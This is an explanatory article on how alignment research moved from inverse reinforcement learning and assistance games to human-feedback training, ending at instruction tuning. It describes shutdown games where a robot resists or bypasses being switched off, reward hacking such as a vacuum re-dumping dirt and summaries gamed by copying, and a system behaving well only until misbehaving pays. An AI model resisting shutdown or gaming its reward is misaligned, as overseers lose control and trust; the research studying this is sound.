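# How alignment research shifted from inverse reinforcement learning to human feedback

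## What were inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, and why did they look promising?

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. One of its oldest problems is how to convey to a machine what that is. Around 2016 to 2018, many researchers expected to solve this problem with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) or assistance games. In IRL, a machine observes people's behaviour and infers the goals behind it. In an assistance game, a human and a machine work towards a shared goal that only the human knows at the start. After 2020, the developers of large language models settled instead on training the models on example answers written by people and on people's judgments of the models' outputs.

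Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and assistance games grew out of reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error. In RL, the designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives higher numbers to better situations or outcomes. For chess, the designer can give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The machine tries actions, collects reward and gradually learns a policy, a rule that says which action to take in each situation. IRL does the reverse and infers a reward function from behaviour.

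Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, turned it into a problem that a computer could solve. The task is to determine the reward function an actor is optimising from measurements of its behaviour over time. *Learning from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, reports that Ng and Russell preferred learning the reward to copying the behaviour because the reward describes a task more compactly and carries over better to new conditions. For example, a robot that has learned that a driver wants to arrive quickly without hitting anyone can work out how to steer on a new road, where steering copied from the old road would be of little help.

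The problem, as Ng and Russell pointed out at once, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons. If every action earns the same reward, then every policy is optimal, including the one the machine observed. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant doesn't change what an agent should do. And the observed behaviour may be too limited to tell rewards apart. A driver who always takes the motorway, for example, may care about speed or may dislike traffic lights. Even with infinite data, several reward functions often fit equally well, as Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, including Russell, note in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since a rescaled reward leads to the same actions. It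 matters when the machine moves to a setting where the possible rewards favour different actions, such as a fast road full of traffic lights. Ng and Russell suggested a rule of thumb for choosing among the rewards that fit, which was to pick the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from its competitors.

People also make mistakes, and an algorithm that treats every action as optimal will read a mistake as a preference. IRL therefore needs a human model, an assumption about how a person's goals and beliefs produce their behaviour. The common choice is noisy rationality, also known as Boltzmann rationality, which assumes that people choose better options with higher probability but sometimes err at random. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), citing work by Ramachandran and Amir from 2007, gives the formula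 as

P(π(s) = a) ∝ exp(β Q*(s, a))

Here π is the person's policy, s the situation and a an action. Q*(s, a) is the total future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that the person would get by taking a now and acting perfectly afterwards. The number β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best action (*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, 2022). If two options are worth 1 and 2, the person takes the better one about 73% of the time with β = 1 and more than 99% of the time with β = 5. An IRL algorithm uses the formula in reverse, looking for rewards that would have made the observed choices likely, so one odd choice no longer rules out an otherwise good explanation. The formula treats human errors as random, which they may not be, and researchers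 later proved that behaviour alone cannot separate a person's values from the person's errors.

### Why learn goals from behaviour?

The main attraction was avoiding hand-written rewards, which can lead to behaviour the designer didn't intend. In a textbook example by Russell and Peter Norvig, a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner for cleaning up dirt. The best policy under that reward is to clean up some dirt, dump it out and clean it up again, for ever. Better training does not help, because this behaviour already earns the most reward.

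Russell regarded this as a flaw in the whole field. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he called building machines to optimise an objective that people supply the "standard model", and argued that outside the laboratory people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly. His everyday example was social media, where algorithms that maximise clicks would learn to make users' clicking more predictable. He cited a magazine article he had co-written, so this example is better treated as a plausible mechanism than as an established finding. His logical point doesn't depend on it, because the vacuum cleaner example is enough to illustrate the problem.

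Evidence about human behaviour, by contrast, was plentiful. In a January 2017 talk, *Provably Beneficial AI*, Russell (2017) gave the "vast amounts of evidence" about how people behave and how others react as one reason for optimism. He also expected commercial pressure to help, since even a modest household robot needs to know what its owners care about. One of his slides showed an imaginary headline about a robot that had cooked the family cat for dinner. But under the heading "Reasons for working hard", he also described people as irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed.

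The AI systems of the time also made the alternatives seem far off. The most celebrated ones played games. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Ke Jie in 2017, and its successor AlphaGo Zero learned by playing millions of games against itself. These programs didn't understand language, so nobody could explain anything to them. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports a remark by Seb Krier of Google DeepMind that it was not clear how anyone would teach human values to such a system. Since these systems relied on reward functions, the natural plan was to find a better reward function. The first large language models did not change Russell's mind. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, still called the language understanding of systems at the time "brittle and often parrot-like" and expected the field to swing back from deep learning towards logic and probability.

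### From watching to cooperating

Plain IRL is not enough to produce a helpful machine, as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) explained with an example. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but if it adopts their reward function as its own, it will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by giving the robot the objective of maximising the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

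A deeper problem is that IRL assumes the person acts efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and efficient behaviour is poor teaching. Someone who makes coffee quickly never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what happens if the pot stays on the hotplate too long. Standard IRL doesn't allow for a person who explains and points things out because they want the robot to learn, or for a robot that asks what the buttons do.

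Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game for two players, a human and a robot. Such games later became known by a broader name, assistance games. At the start, a state of the world and a parameter θ, which determines what the human values, are drawn at random. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the probability of each value. At every step, both players observe the state and choose an action, each sees what the other did, and the world moves to a new state. Both players are scored by the human's reward function. The rules don't require the human to teach or the robot to learn, but in the best solutions they do so because it raises their shared reward.

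In a small example about office supplies, a paperclip is worth θ, which lies between 0 and 1, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human moves first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. At the start, the robot treats all values of θ as equally likely.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human slightly prefers staples. An expert in the IRL sense takes the option with the highest immediate reward, which is two staples, for a reward of 1.02. The robot assumes the human is such an expert and concludes that θ is somewhere below 0.5. Its average estimate becomes 0.25, which makes staples look three times as valuable as paperclips, so it makes 90 staples. If the human had instead made one of each, giving up 0.02 of reward, the robot would have inferred that the two are equally valuable and made 50 of each.

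| Human makes | Human's step is worth | Robot's estimate of θ | Robot makes | Robot's step is worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 0.50 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The human thus gives up 0.02 and gains 4.08 overall. Making one of each is also best at other values of θ near 0.5. Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), which falls below 51 once θ exceeds 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the human should make one of each for any θ between about 0.446 and 0.554, while the IRL expert does so only at exactly 0.5. This is a problem for anyone building on IRL, because people who understand how the robot learns have good reason to violate the assumption about them that its learning depends on.

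Planning for two agents who each hold private information is usually very hard, and the time that general methods need grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. In an assistance game, however, θ is the only private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such a game can therefore be reduced to a planning problem for a single agent under uncertainty (a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP), in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states times the number of possible values of θ. The robot can play optimally using only the current state and its present beliefs about θ, without remembering everything that has happened. This saving is exponential, but the remaining problem can still be very difficult. The reduction also requires one planner to choose the policies of both players, although a human can't be programmed. Hadfield-Menell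 and colleagues conceded that this is "clearly infeasible in reality".

They also ran a simulation in which a "human" moved through a grid while the robot watched. The robot then had to collect reward on its own from a random starting point. When the human went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there, the robot learned where that spot was and little else. When the human took an instructive route past every area of high reward, the robot did better on all three of the researchers' measures, across 500 randomly drawn sets of values. Because the human was another algorithm, the experiment measured how much good teaching helps the robot but didn't test whether real people would teach that way.

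### The off switch

The result that drew most attention to assistance games concerned shutdown. A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being turned off because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) gave a robot three options: carry out an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to switch it off. Suppose the robot thinks the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the human. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Letting the human decide is worth 5 on average, because a rational human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The robot therefore has an incentive to leave the switch alone, since the human's decision carries information about the goal. This incentive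 disappears when the robot is certain of the goal. It can reverse when the human is unreliable, which is why a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off.

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Ryan Carey (2017) replied that the argument fails where an off switch matters most. A robot's uncertainty covers only the possibilities its designers included, and the true goal may not be among them, a problem called misspecification. Carey built a game in which the robot has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases, the error makes the robot mistake a disastrous action for a very beneficial one, and it carries on even if the human orders it to stop. These cases make up 5% of the total and lose the human 50 points each, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. The human can never gain more than 2 points, so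 no strategy makes the game worth playing. If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the shutdown command, the human can expect to gain 0.9 points, but the problem returns if a faulty robot finds a way around the switch.

Carey accepted that the theorem holds if the designers have the possible goals and their starting probabilities right, but argued that people want an off switch precisely in case the designers have them wrong. This seems correct, and it narrows the original result a good deal, because uncertainty about the goal makes a robot defer only on questions it treats as open. A later paper from Russell's own centre, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), found a further limit: a robot with private information may sometimes do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

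### How dominant was the programme?

In August 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, with Russell as its head. This was more than twice the roughly $2.1 million that Russell had from other sources for his and his students' research. The first possible research topic listed was value alignment, for example through IRL from sources such as text and video. Conn (2016), announcing the launch on the Future of Life Institute's website in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, also described value alignment as the centre's focus. Open Philanthropy wrote that it knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI, which helps to explain why one research group's ideas had so much influence. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial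 Intelligence (2021)* records a renewal of $11,955,246 over a further five years.

Rival approaches existed throughout, and money and standing do not prove that most researchers agreed. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues studied how to make a machine that already has a goal also willing to be switched off; the best they achieved was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In 2017 OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's choices between pairs of short clips, and the later methods descend from that experiment. That same year *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* treated CIRL as one of several alternatives to ordinary RL, alongside semi-supervised RL and learning values from stories. It examined whether a machine can still learn the true reward when bugs, faulty sensors or its own tampering distort the reward it observes. The researchers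 concluded that in most realistic settings a machine could do so with the other two methods but not with CIRL, though they had worked out the condition for CIRL only heuristically.

Russell made the fullest case for the programme in the book *Human Compatible* (2019), based on three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is initially uncertain about what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell wanted to rebuild AI around uncertain objectives, much as the field had accepted in the 1980s that machines must be uncertain about the state of the world. He hoped for theorems showing that people are better off with such machines. He left large questions open, including how a machine should weigh the interests of different people and how to keep it from changing people's preferences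 to make them easier to satisfy.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had led the work on both games, claimed less for them. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, he described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool for finding where the communication of goals can go wrong. He thought that building a current system as the solution to an assistance game would not meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because a machine powerful enough to be dangerous would have to track its uncertainty about human goals far better than any existing inference method could.

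## Why did researchers doubt that values could be read from behaviour?

Others besides Hadfield-Menell doubted that machines could infer human goals well enough. In 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's centre, collected the main arguments in *Value Learning*, a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion. The first part covered "ambitious value learning", which means using human behaviour to infer a full set of values for an AI system to maximise. Garriga Alonso (2019) called this the "traditional" research agenda of AI safety in *Ambitious Value Learning*, an announcement for a Cambridge reading group. Several of the critics whose posts Shah reprinted thought the approach was worth pursuing and wanted to make its problems known.

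### A complete record of behaviour is not enough

The mildest argument was that nobody had solved the problem of inferring values from behaviour, even in an idealised form. In 2015 Paul Christiano, who later worked on the experiment with pairs of clips, imagined a machine with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano called this the "easy goal inference problem" because it assumes away scarce data and slow computers, but he still considered it wide open.

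The table is enough to imitate the person, but doing better than the person is harder. Suppose the table describes a chess player who falls into the same trap every time. A program that predicts this player perfectly will fall into the trap too. To play better on the player's behalf, it must treat the blunder as a mistake and winning as the goal. The table doesn't label either one, and more accurate predictions wouldn't supply the labels. Christiano concluded that the model of human error is "the main affair".

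The models of human error used at the time, such as noisy rationality, were crude, whereas human decisions come from a complicated mix of processes shaped by evolution. Christiano thought that describing how people depart from rationality would be about as hard as describing all of human behaviour. Looking for what the brain is "really" optimising wouldn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

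Christiano accepted that simple models of human error work in narrow domains, such as driving, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. His version let the machine ask people questions, but this doesn't remove the difficulty, because their answers can be mistaken too. Still, he called the approach "particularly promising", since researchers could start building and testing such systems immediately. His argument shows that the approach lacked something essential, but it doesn't prove that nobody could supply it.

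### What happens when the human model is wrong

In 2017 Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans examined what a learner infers when its model of the human is wrong. In one of their examples, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she either works, with a penalty of 1, or puts it off, with no penalty. Finishing earns her a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with delay. The learner knows the penalties and has to infer R. A perfectly rational person would do the task on the first day or never. Alice waits until the last day, as people often do with things they care about.

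Steinhardt and Evans ran two learners on Alice's choices. The first assumed that she was noisily rational, with an unknown amount of noise. After she had delayed for six days, it assigned a very high probability to R being below 1, meaning that the task wasn't worth the effort to her. When she finally did the work, its average estimate of R was little higher than at the start, because it attributed the whole sequence to a high level of random noise. The second learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a bias towards the present that makes effort today seem worse than the same effort tomorrow. It never assigned a high probability to Alice not caring about the task.

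The second learner did better because the researchers had included the right bias in its list. Learners can misread behaviour in many other ways. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a learner that assumes they knew this will infer that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting their passwords, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that they like resetting them.

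Checking a learner's predictions won't reliably show whether it has misread a person's values. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work, such as studying, to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers the person enjoys the work will predict 99% of the days correctly. A learner that infers the goal could reach 100%, but a small flaw elsewhere in its model could push it below 99%, making the wrong explanation the better predictor. The mistake matters when a shortcut to the goal appears, because the first learner will predict that the person carries on with the boring work. Steinhardt and Evans considered the objection that finer details, such as how the person studies, would reveal the goal. They replied that language researchers had similarly expected grammar to help predict text, yet models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words had done better than models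 built on grammatical trees.

They also questioned how much of the "vast amounts of evidence" Russell hoped to use was in a usable form. Standard IRL needs a list of situations and actions, and a model of how actions change the world. Sensors can supply these for a driver parking a car. A video of two pilots contains neither, and an important action may be a nod or a slight nudge of the controls. If one pilot hits an attacker by reflex, someone has to decide whether that counts as an action that reveals values. Website logs record what people saw and clicked, but not what they did offline. They may show a student reading course notes every day, but not the exam or the internship that followed.

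Even with better data, researchers could misread a person's values. In one example, Bob, a long-term smoker, would go on smoking even if a perfectly effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour well in many imagined situations, but most people would hesitate to accept it because of what they know about addiction. That knowledge is hard to write down as a formal assumption. One possible solution is to give more weight to choices that people make after reflection, but Steinhardt and Evans regarded turning this idea into a safe algorithm as an open problem.

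### How accurate does a human model have to be?

No human model will ever be perfect, so it matters greatly whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of recorded actions, they could construct an imaginary person who differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, while the error in the inferred reward, measured as a squared distance, exceeds half the largest possible value. The example is contrived, since this person departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

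The encouraging result puts a limit on the average error:

E[‖θ̃ − θ\*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[D(π\* ‖ π̃)]

Here θ\* is the true reward parameters and θ̃ the inferred ones. D measures how far the person's real policy π\* is from the assumed policy π̃, and c is a positive constant. Halving the error in the human model halves the limit on the error in the reward. The result requires a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task that violates this condition. But in their experiments, which included a lunar-landing game and demonstrations by real people, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the inferred reward.

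Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, at Oxford, were more pessimistic in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They found that a learner that assumes noisy rationality can recover a reward with the correct optimal policies even when people's errors don't follow the usual formula, as long as people take every action with some probability and the best actions with the highest. A learner that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate errors in its assumption like this. But neither learner is guaranteed to get the right result if it has the wrong discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes one step later.

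Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, later proved that even a tiny error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward almost unrelated to the true one. This happens because some changes to a reward don't affect behaviour. Suppose a person gets a bonus of γΦ(s′) for entering a state s′ and a penalty of Φ(s) for leaving a state s, where γ is the discount rate. Over time the bonuses and penalties cancel, so the person acts the same way however large Φ is. But they cancel only at the right discount rate. If the learner uses 0.99 when the true rate is 0.98, 1% of Φ is left over. When Φ is 10,000, the remainder is 100, which is enough to outweigh a true reward of 1.

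Skalse and Abate also criticised the way Hong and colleagues measured error. Rescaling a reward can move it a long way in squared distance without changing which actions are best, while two tiny rewards can be very close even though the best actions under them are opposite. This criticism is sound, but the 2024 theorems concern the worst case and don't show how often large errors occur. Restricting the possible rewards might rule out some bad cases, as long as the true reward is still allowed. In *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, Skalse wrote that if errors in the reward are not roughly proportional to errors in the human model, "we should probably give up on IRL". He thought the question worth settling because IRL can learn from far more data than methods that need people to label examples.

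### The same behaviour fits opposite goals

The strongest of the arguments in Shah's collection rests on a proof. In 2018 Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divided a person into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. At least three very different explanations always fit it:

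| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| No goal | 0 for everything | Behaves as the person does, whatever the reward |

Any reward is consistent with a person's behaviour, because the planner that produces the behaviour may not depend on the reward. The older ambiguity that Ng and Russell described becomes smaller if one can watch a rational agent in many different settings, but this one remains even when the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation. It is also dangerous, because whatever policy a machine adopts, there is a possible human reward for which its loss is at least half the largest loss that any policy could have.

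When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any planner and reward that fit a person's behaviour can be used to generate that behaviour, so no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The three explanations in the table need only that description and a few short instructions, which puts them among the simplest possible. Turning a correct explanation into its opposite also adds very little length, since it takes only two minus signs, one for the reward and one for the planner. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

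The proof assumes a programming language in which those instructions are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Mindermann and Armstrong also conjectured that the correct explanation is more complicated than the three in the table. Their evidence was that human biases are intricate and that judgments of rationality vary between cultures and even within one person. The main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture, because if the correct explanation were equally simple, it would only tie with the wrong ones.

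The result leaves open the use of further assumptions. People attribute motives to one another all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong called these "normative assumptions" and hoped a small number would be enough. When introducing a reprint of an earlier post by Armstrong, Shah gave "Not without more assumptions" as their answer to whether a machine could learn biases and values together.

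### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to find out how few assumptions were needed to infer rewards from behaviour. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, they trained a neural network to act as the planner. The demonstrators were simulated agents that moved through small grids, and some were short-sighted, overconfident or prone to temptation. In one version, the researchers revealed the true rewards for 7,000 of 8,000 demonstrations so that the network could learn the biases before inferring the remaining rewards. In the other, they revealed no rewards but first trained the network to plan optimally, which meant assuming that the demonstrators were nearly rational.

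Averaged over all the demonstrators, the first version's inferred rewards led to 89.5% of the best possible score, and the second version reached about 86%. The same kind of network got 79.7% when it assumed noisy rationality and 67.0% when it assumed perfect rationality. Learning the biases therefore helped, although the network was an imprecise planner. The results for a perfectly rational demonstrator show both this cost and what happened without the starting assumption:

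| Planner | Score from the inferred reward | Actions predicted correctly in new grids |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planning algorithm | 98.1% | 25.7% |
| Network trained to plan optimally first | 88.5% | 63.6% |
| Network without that training | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The network that best predicted actions was nearly useless for finding out what the demonstrator wanted, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. The accuracy figures should be read with some caution because several actions are often equally good. The exact algorithm was also fragile, and its score fell to 8.7% when the otherwise rational demonstrator sometimes made random errors. Shah and colleagues, whose experiments included no real people, called their findings mixed and recommended combining learning from data with known facts about human biases.

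In a 2020 interview with Filan, Shah mostly agreed with a modest defence of noisy rationality as a model of humans. The defence was that it gives every action a reasonable probability and better actions a higher one, as a useful model should. But under this model, a systematic mistake still tends to count as a preference. Shah had also given up the project's original motivation, the idea that a superintelligent system would maximise some utility function and that the main task was to give it the right one.

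Researchers are still working on better models of human behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) tries to learn the link between behaviour and reward directly from data, even when the behaviour is far from optimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still learning, whereas most earlier methods assumed people's policies stay fixed.

### Could language models supply the missing assumptions?

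Russell doubted that Mindermann and Armstrong's result mattered much in practice. He argued that it would be ridiculous to suppose Garry Kasparov had been trying to lose when he won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he had sometimes won against his young daughter while trying to lose. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the context, which the moves alone don't provide.

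In *Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences*, Armstrong suggested that language models had picked up this knowledge from human writing. He told GPT-3 that Kasparov had made a poor queen move in a match for $700,000 and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. When the opponent was a young daughter whom Kasparov wanted to encourage, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoyment.

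This answers the impossibility result, which only rules out inferring goals without added assumptions, but how far the answer extends is less certain. Armstrong warned that a system might use words such as "flourishing" correctly in text without meaning what people mean by them. A commenter objected that written claims about why people act are often inaccurate. Another found that the original GPT-3 gave creative but unhelpful answers to the same questions, while a version trained on human feedback gave the sensible answers Armstrong had reported. The original model may have had the relevant knowledge and not used it, but in this small test only the version trained on feedback gave useful answers.

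### Do the objections apply to people's judgments?

Choosing the better of two answers is also behaviour, so some of these objections apply to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a system to produce outputs that people would rate highly. Skalse notes in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* that this method also relies on a model of human behaviour. It assumes that ratings reflect what people value, apart from some random noise.

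Mindermann and Armstrong's result applies fully to human feedback too. Someone who picks answer A over answer B may prefer A, or may prefer B and choose against that preference. Developers rule out the second possibility by making a normative assumption, that people mostly pick what they value. This is more plausible than assuming that people mostly live as they would like to. For example, someone who smokes every day might still prefer the answer that helps them quit. But ratings are an imperfect measure of values, since Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

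Christiano's problem recurs wherever raters make mistakes. People can often recognise an answer better than any they could write, so a system can learn from their ratings to outperform them. But if they regularly believe confident falsehoods, their ratings won't show that these are errors, and training will encourage more of them.

The practical problems that Steinhardt and Evans raised largely disappear when raters compare answers. A rater sees both answers on a screen, so nobody has to work out from a video what the options were. A single comparison of finished answers also doesn't require guessing how the rater discounts future rewards. Missing information remains a problem, because a rater who wrongly believes a drug works may prefer the answer that recommends it.

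## How did human feedback and instruction tuning take over?

Christiano had argued in 2015 that inferring goals from behaviour was an unsolved problem even with unlimited data. He favoured a more direct plan, in which people would rate an AI system's actions by how much they expected to like the consequences. Developers would then train the system to take highly rated actions, so nobody would have to define human values formally.

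Christiano expected the plan to run into problems eventually, because people can misjudge consequences and a capable system might behave well only until it could gain by misbehaving. But before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, objected instead that human judgments cost too much. An RL agent may need thousands of hours of practice, and nobody could afford to have people score all of it. In 2023, Christiano wrote that much of the earlier work on alignment was necessary only if this objection was correct.

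### How RLHF works

RLHF reduces the number of outputs people must judge by training a second neural network, the reward model, to predict their judgments. People judge a small sample of the system's outputs, and the reward model scores the rest.

For a language model, the process starts with a person picking the best of two or more answers to the same prompt. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons because people made them much more consistently than they gave scores.

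The reward model assigns each answer a number, r. A formula called the Bradley-Terry model turns the numbers for two answers, A and B, into the probability that a person prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This is the noisy-rationality formula with β = 1, applied to a choice between two answers. Only the gap between the two numbers matters, so a gap of 1 again gives the higher-scored answer about a 73% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives it about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −log P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the person's choice. The loss is 0.31 if the model scored the chosen answer 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scored it 1 lower.

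RL then trains the policy, here the language model itself, to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is reliable only for text similar to what people judged, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy in training, π₀ the starting model and λ the strength of the penalty. If λ is 0.1 and the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, that answer loses about 0.23 points.

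Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) give the best possible policy under this rule in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(r/λ) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With λ = 1, one extra point of reward makes an answer 2.7 times as likely relative to the others. With λ = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. RLHF therefore shifts probability among answers that the starting model could already give, so its results depend heavily on how good the starting model is.

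### Robots and video games

The 2017 experiment tested whether people could supply enough feedback. Christiano had considered simulating the human judgments, but Dario Amodei, his manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to use real people. The raters watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and took three to five seconds to choose the better clip in each pair. The agents had no access to the task's true score.

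On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. In the driving game Enduro, the agent trained on human feedback did better than one trained with the same kind of RL algorithm on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

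Christiano and colleagues also taught agents behaviours for which no reward function existed. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. People can recognise a good backflip, but they can't easily demonstrate one in a one-legged body, as standard IRL would have required.

Raters judged less than 1% of the agents' experience. For an Atari game, about 5,000 comparisons cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. For tasks like this, these figures answered the objection about cost. The researchers described their method as an instance of cooperative IRL in which people can act only by stating preferences.

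One test showed why the feedback had to continue throughout training. When the reward model learned only from clips collected at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced endless rallies.

### From clips to text

Christiano wanted to try language next. In mid-2017 he built a prototype with help from Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher. They used LSTMs, an older type of neural network than the transformers behind later language models, and the results did not look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI around the same time, was more convinced that language models were the right place to study human feedback. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which finished its first project in 2019.

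In that project, Ziegler and colleagues used a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. One task was continuing passages from books in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Raters picked the best of four continuations. When the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, people preferred its text to the original model's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Training on 20,000 choices worked no better.

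Summarising was harder. After training on 60,000 human judgments, the model produced summaries that raters preferred to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. But the model mostly copied whole sentences from the original text, and raters liked a copy of the first three sentences even better. They were rewarding something other than what the researchers wanted. The researchers had told them to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and a rater can check a copied sentence quickly. Copying did keep the summaries truthful. The researchers counted 26 of 30 Reddit summaries as accurate, against 8 of 30 from a model trained to imitate human-written summaries.

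Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. In its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), the team supervised the raters more closely, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback and answering their questions in a shared chat room. Raters now agreed with the researchers on 77% of pairs, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with one another.

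The method worked much better with about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger trained only to imitate human summaries. Part of the improvement came from longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred those of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time. The feedback models also summarised news articles well, although their summarisation training used only Reddit posts.

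Stiennon and colleagues also measured the effect of optimizing a policy more strongly for the reward model's score. As they weakened the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, the summaries first improved and then got worse. Eventually, the predicted scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### Following instructions

These models each did one job, but a general assistant has to handle requests that its developers never anticipated. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) found a way to train for this without any comparisons. They used supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a pretrained model to imitate example answers. They applied it to many tasks phrased as instructions and called this instruction tuning.

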